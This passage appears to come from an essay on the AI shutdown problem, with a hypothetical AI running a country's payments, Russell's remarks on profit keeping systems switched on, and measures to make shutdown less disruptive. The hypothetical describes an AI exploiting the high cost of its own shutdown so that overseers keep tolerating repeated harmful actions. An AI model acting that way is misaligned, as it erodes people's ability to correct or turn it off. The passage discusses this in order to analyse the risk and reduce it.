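Suppose instead that an AI runs a country's payments, and turning it off would be worth −30 because shops and employers couldn't pay anyone for a week. The AI proposes an action worth −10. A perfectly rational person who judges that action on its own will allow it, since losing 10 is better than losing 30. If the AI does the same thing four times, the total loss is 40, which is more than the loss from a shutdown. But each time she decides, the earlier losses are in the past and the next one is only 10. She should press the switch early if she expects the losses to continue, but she may not know that they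 will. As long as nobody will press the switch, the AI has no reason to interfere with it.

Russell made a similar point in the 2019 exchange. He said that even after Facebook changed its objective, people couldn't switch the system off, because it belonged to a corporation designed to maximise profit. He compared this with fossil-fuel companies, which had known about global warming for decades and had outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. In both cases the machinery could physically be switched off, but the people with the power to do so were making money from keeping it running.

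Owners can make a shutdown less disruptive by keeping staff who can do the AI's work and by rehearsing the shutdown, as hospitals test their emergency generators. They can also divide the work among separate systems so that they can turn one off without stopping the rest. These precautions cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so a competitor that skips them can charge less.
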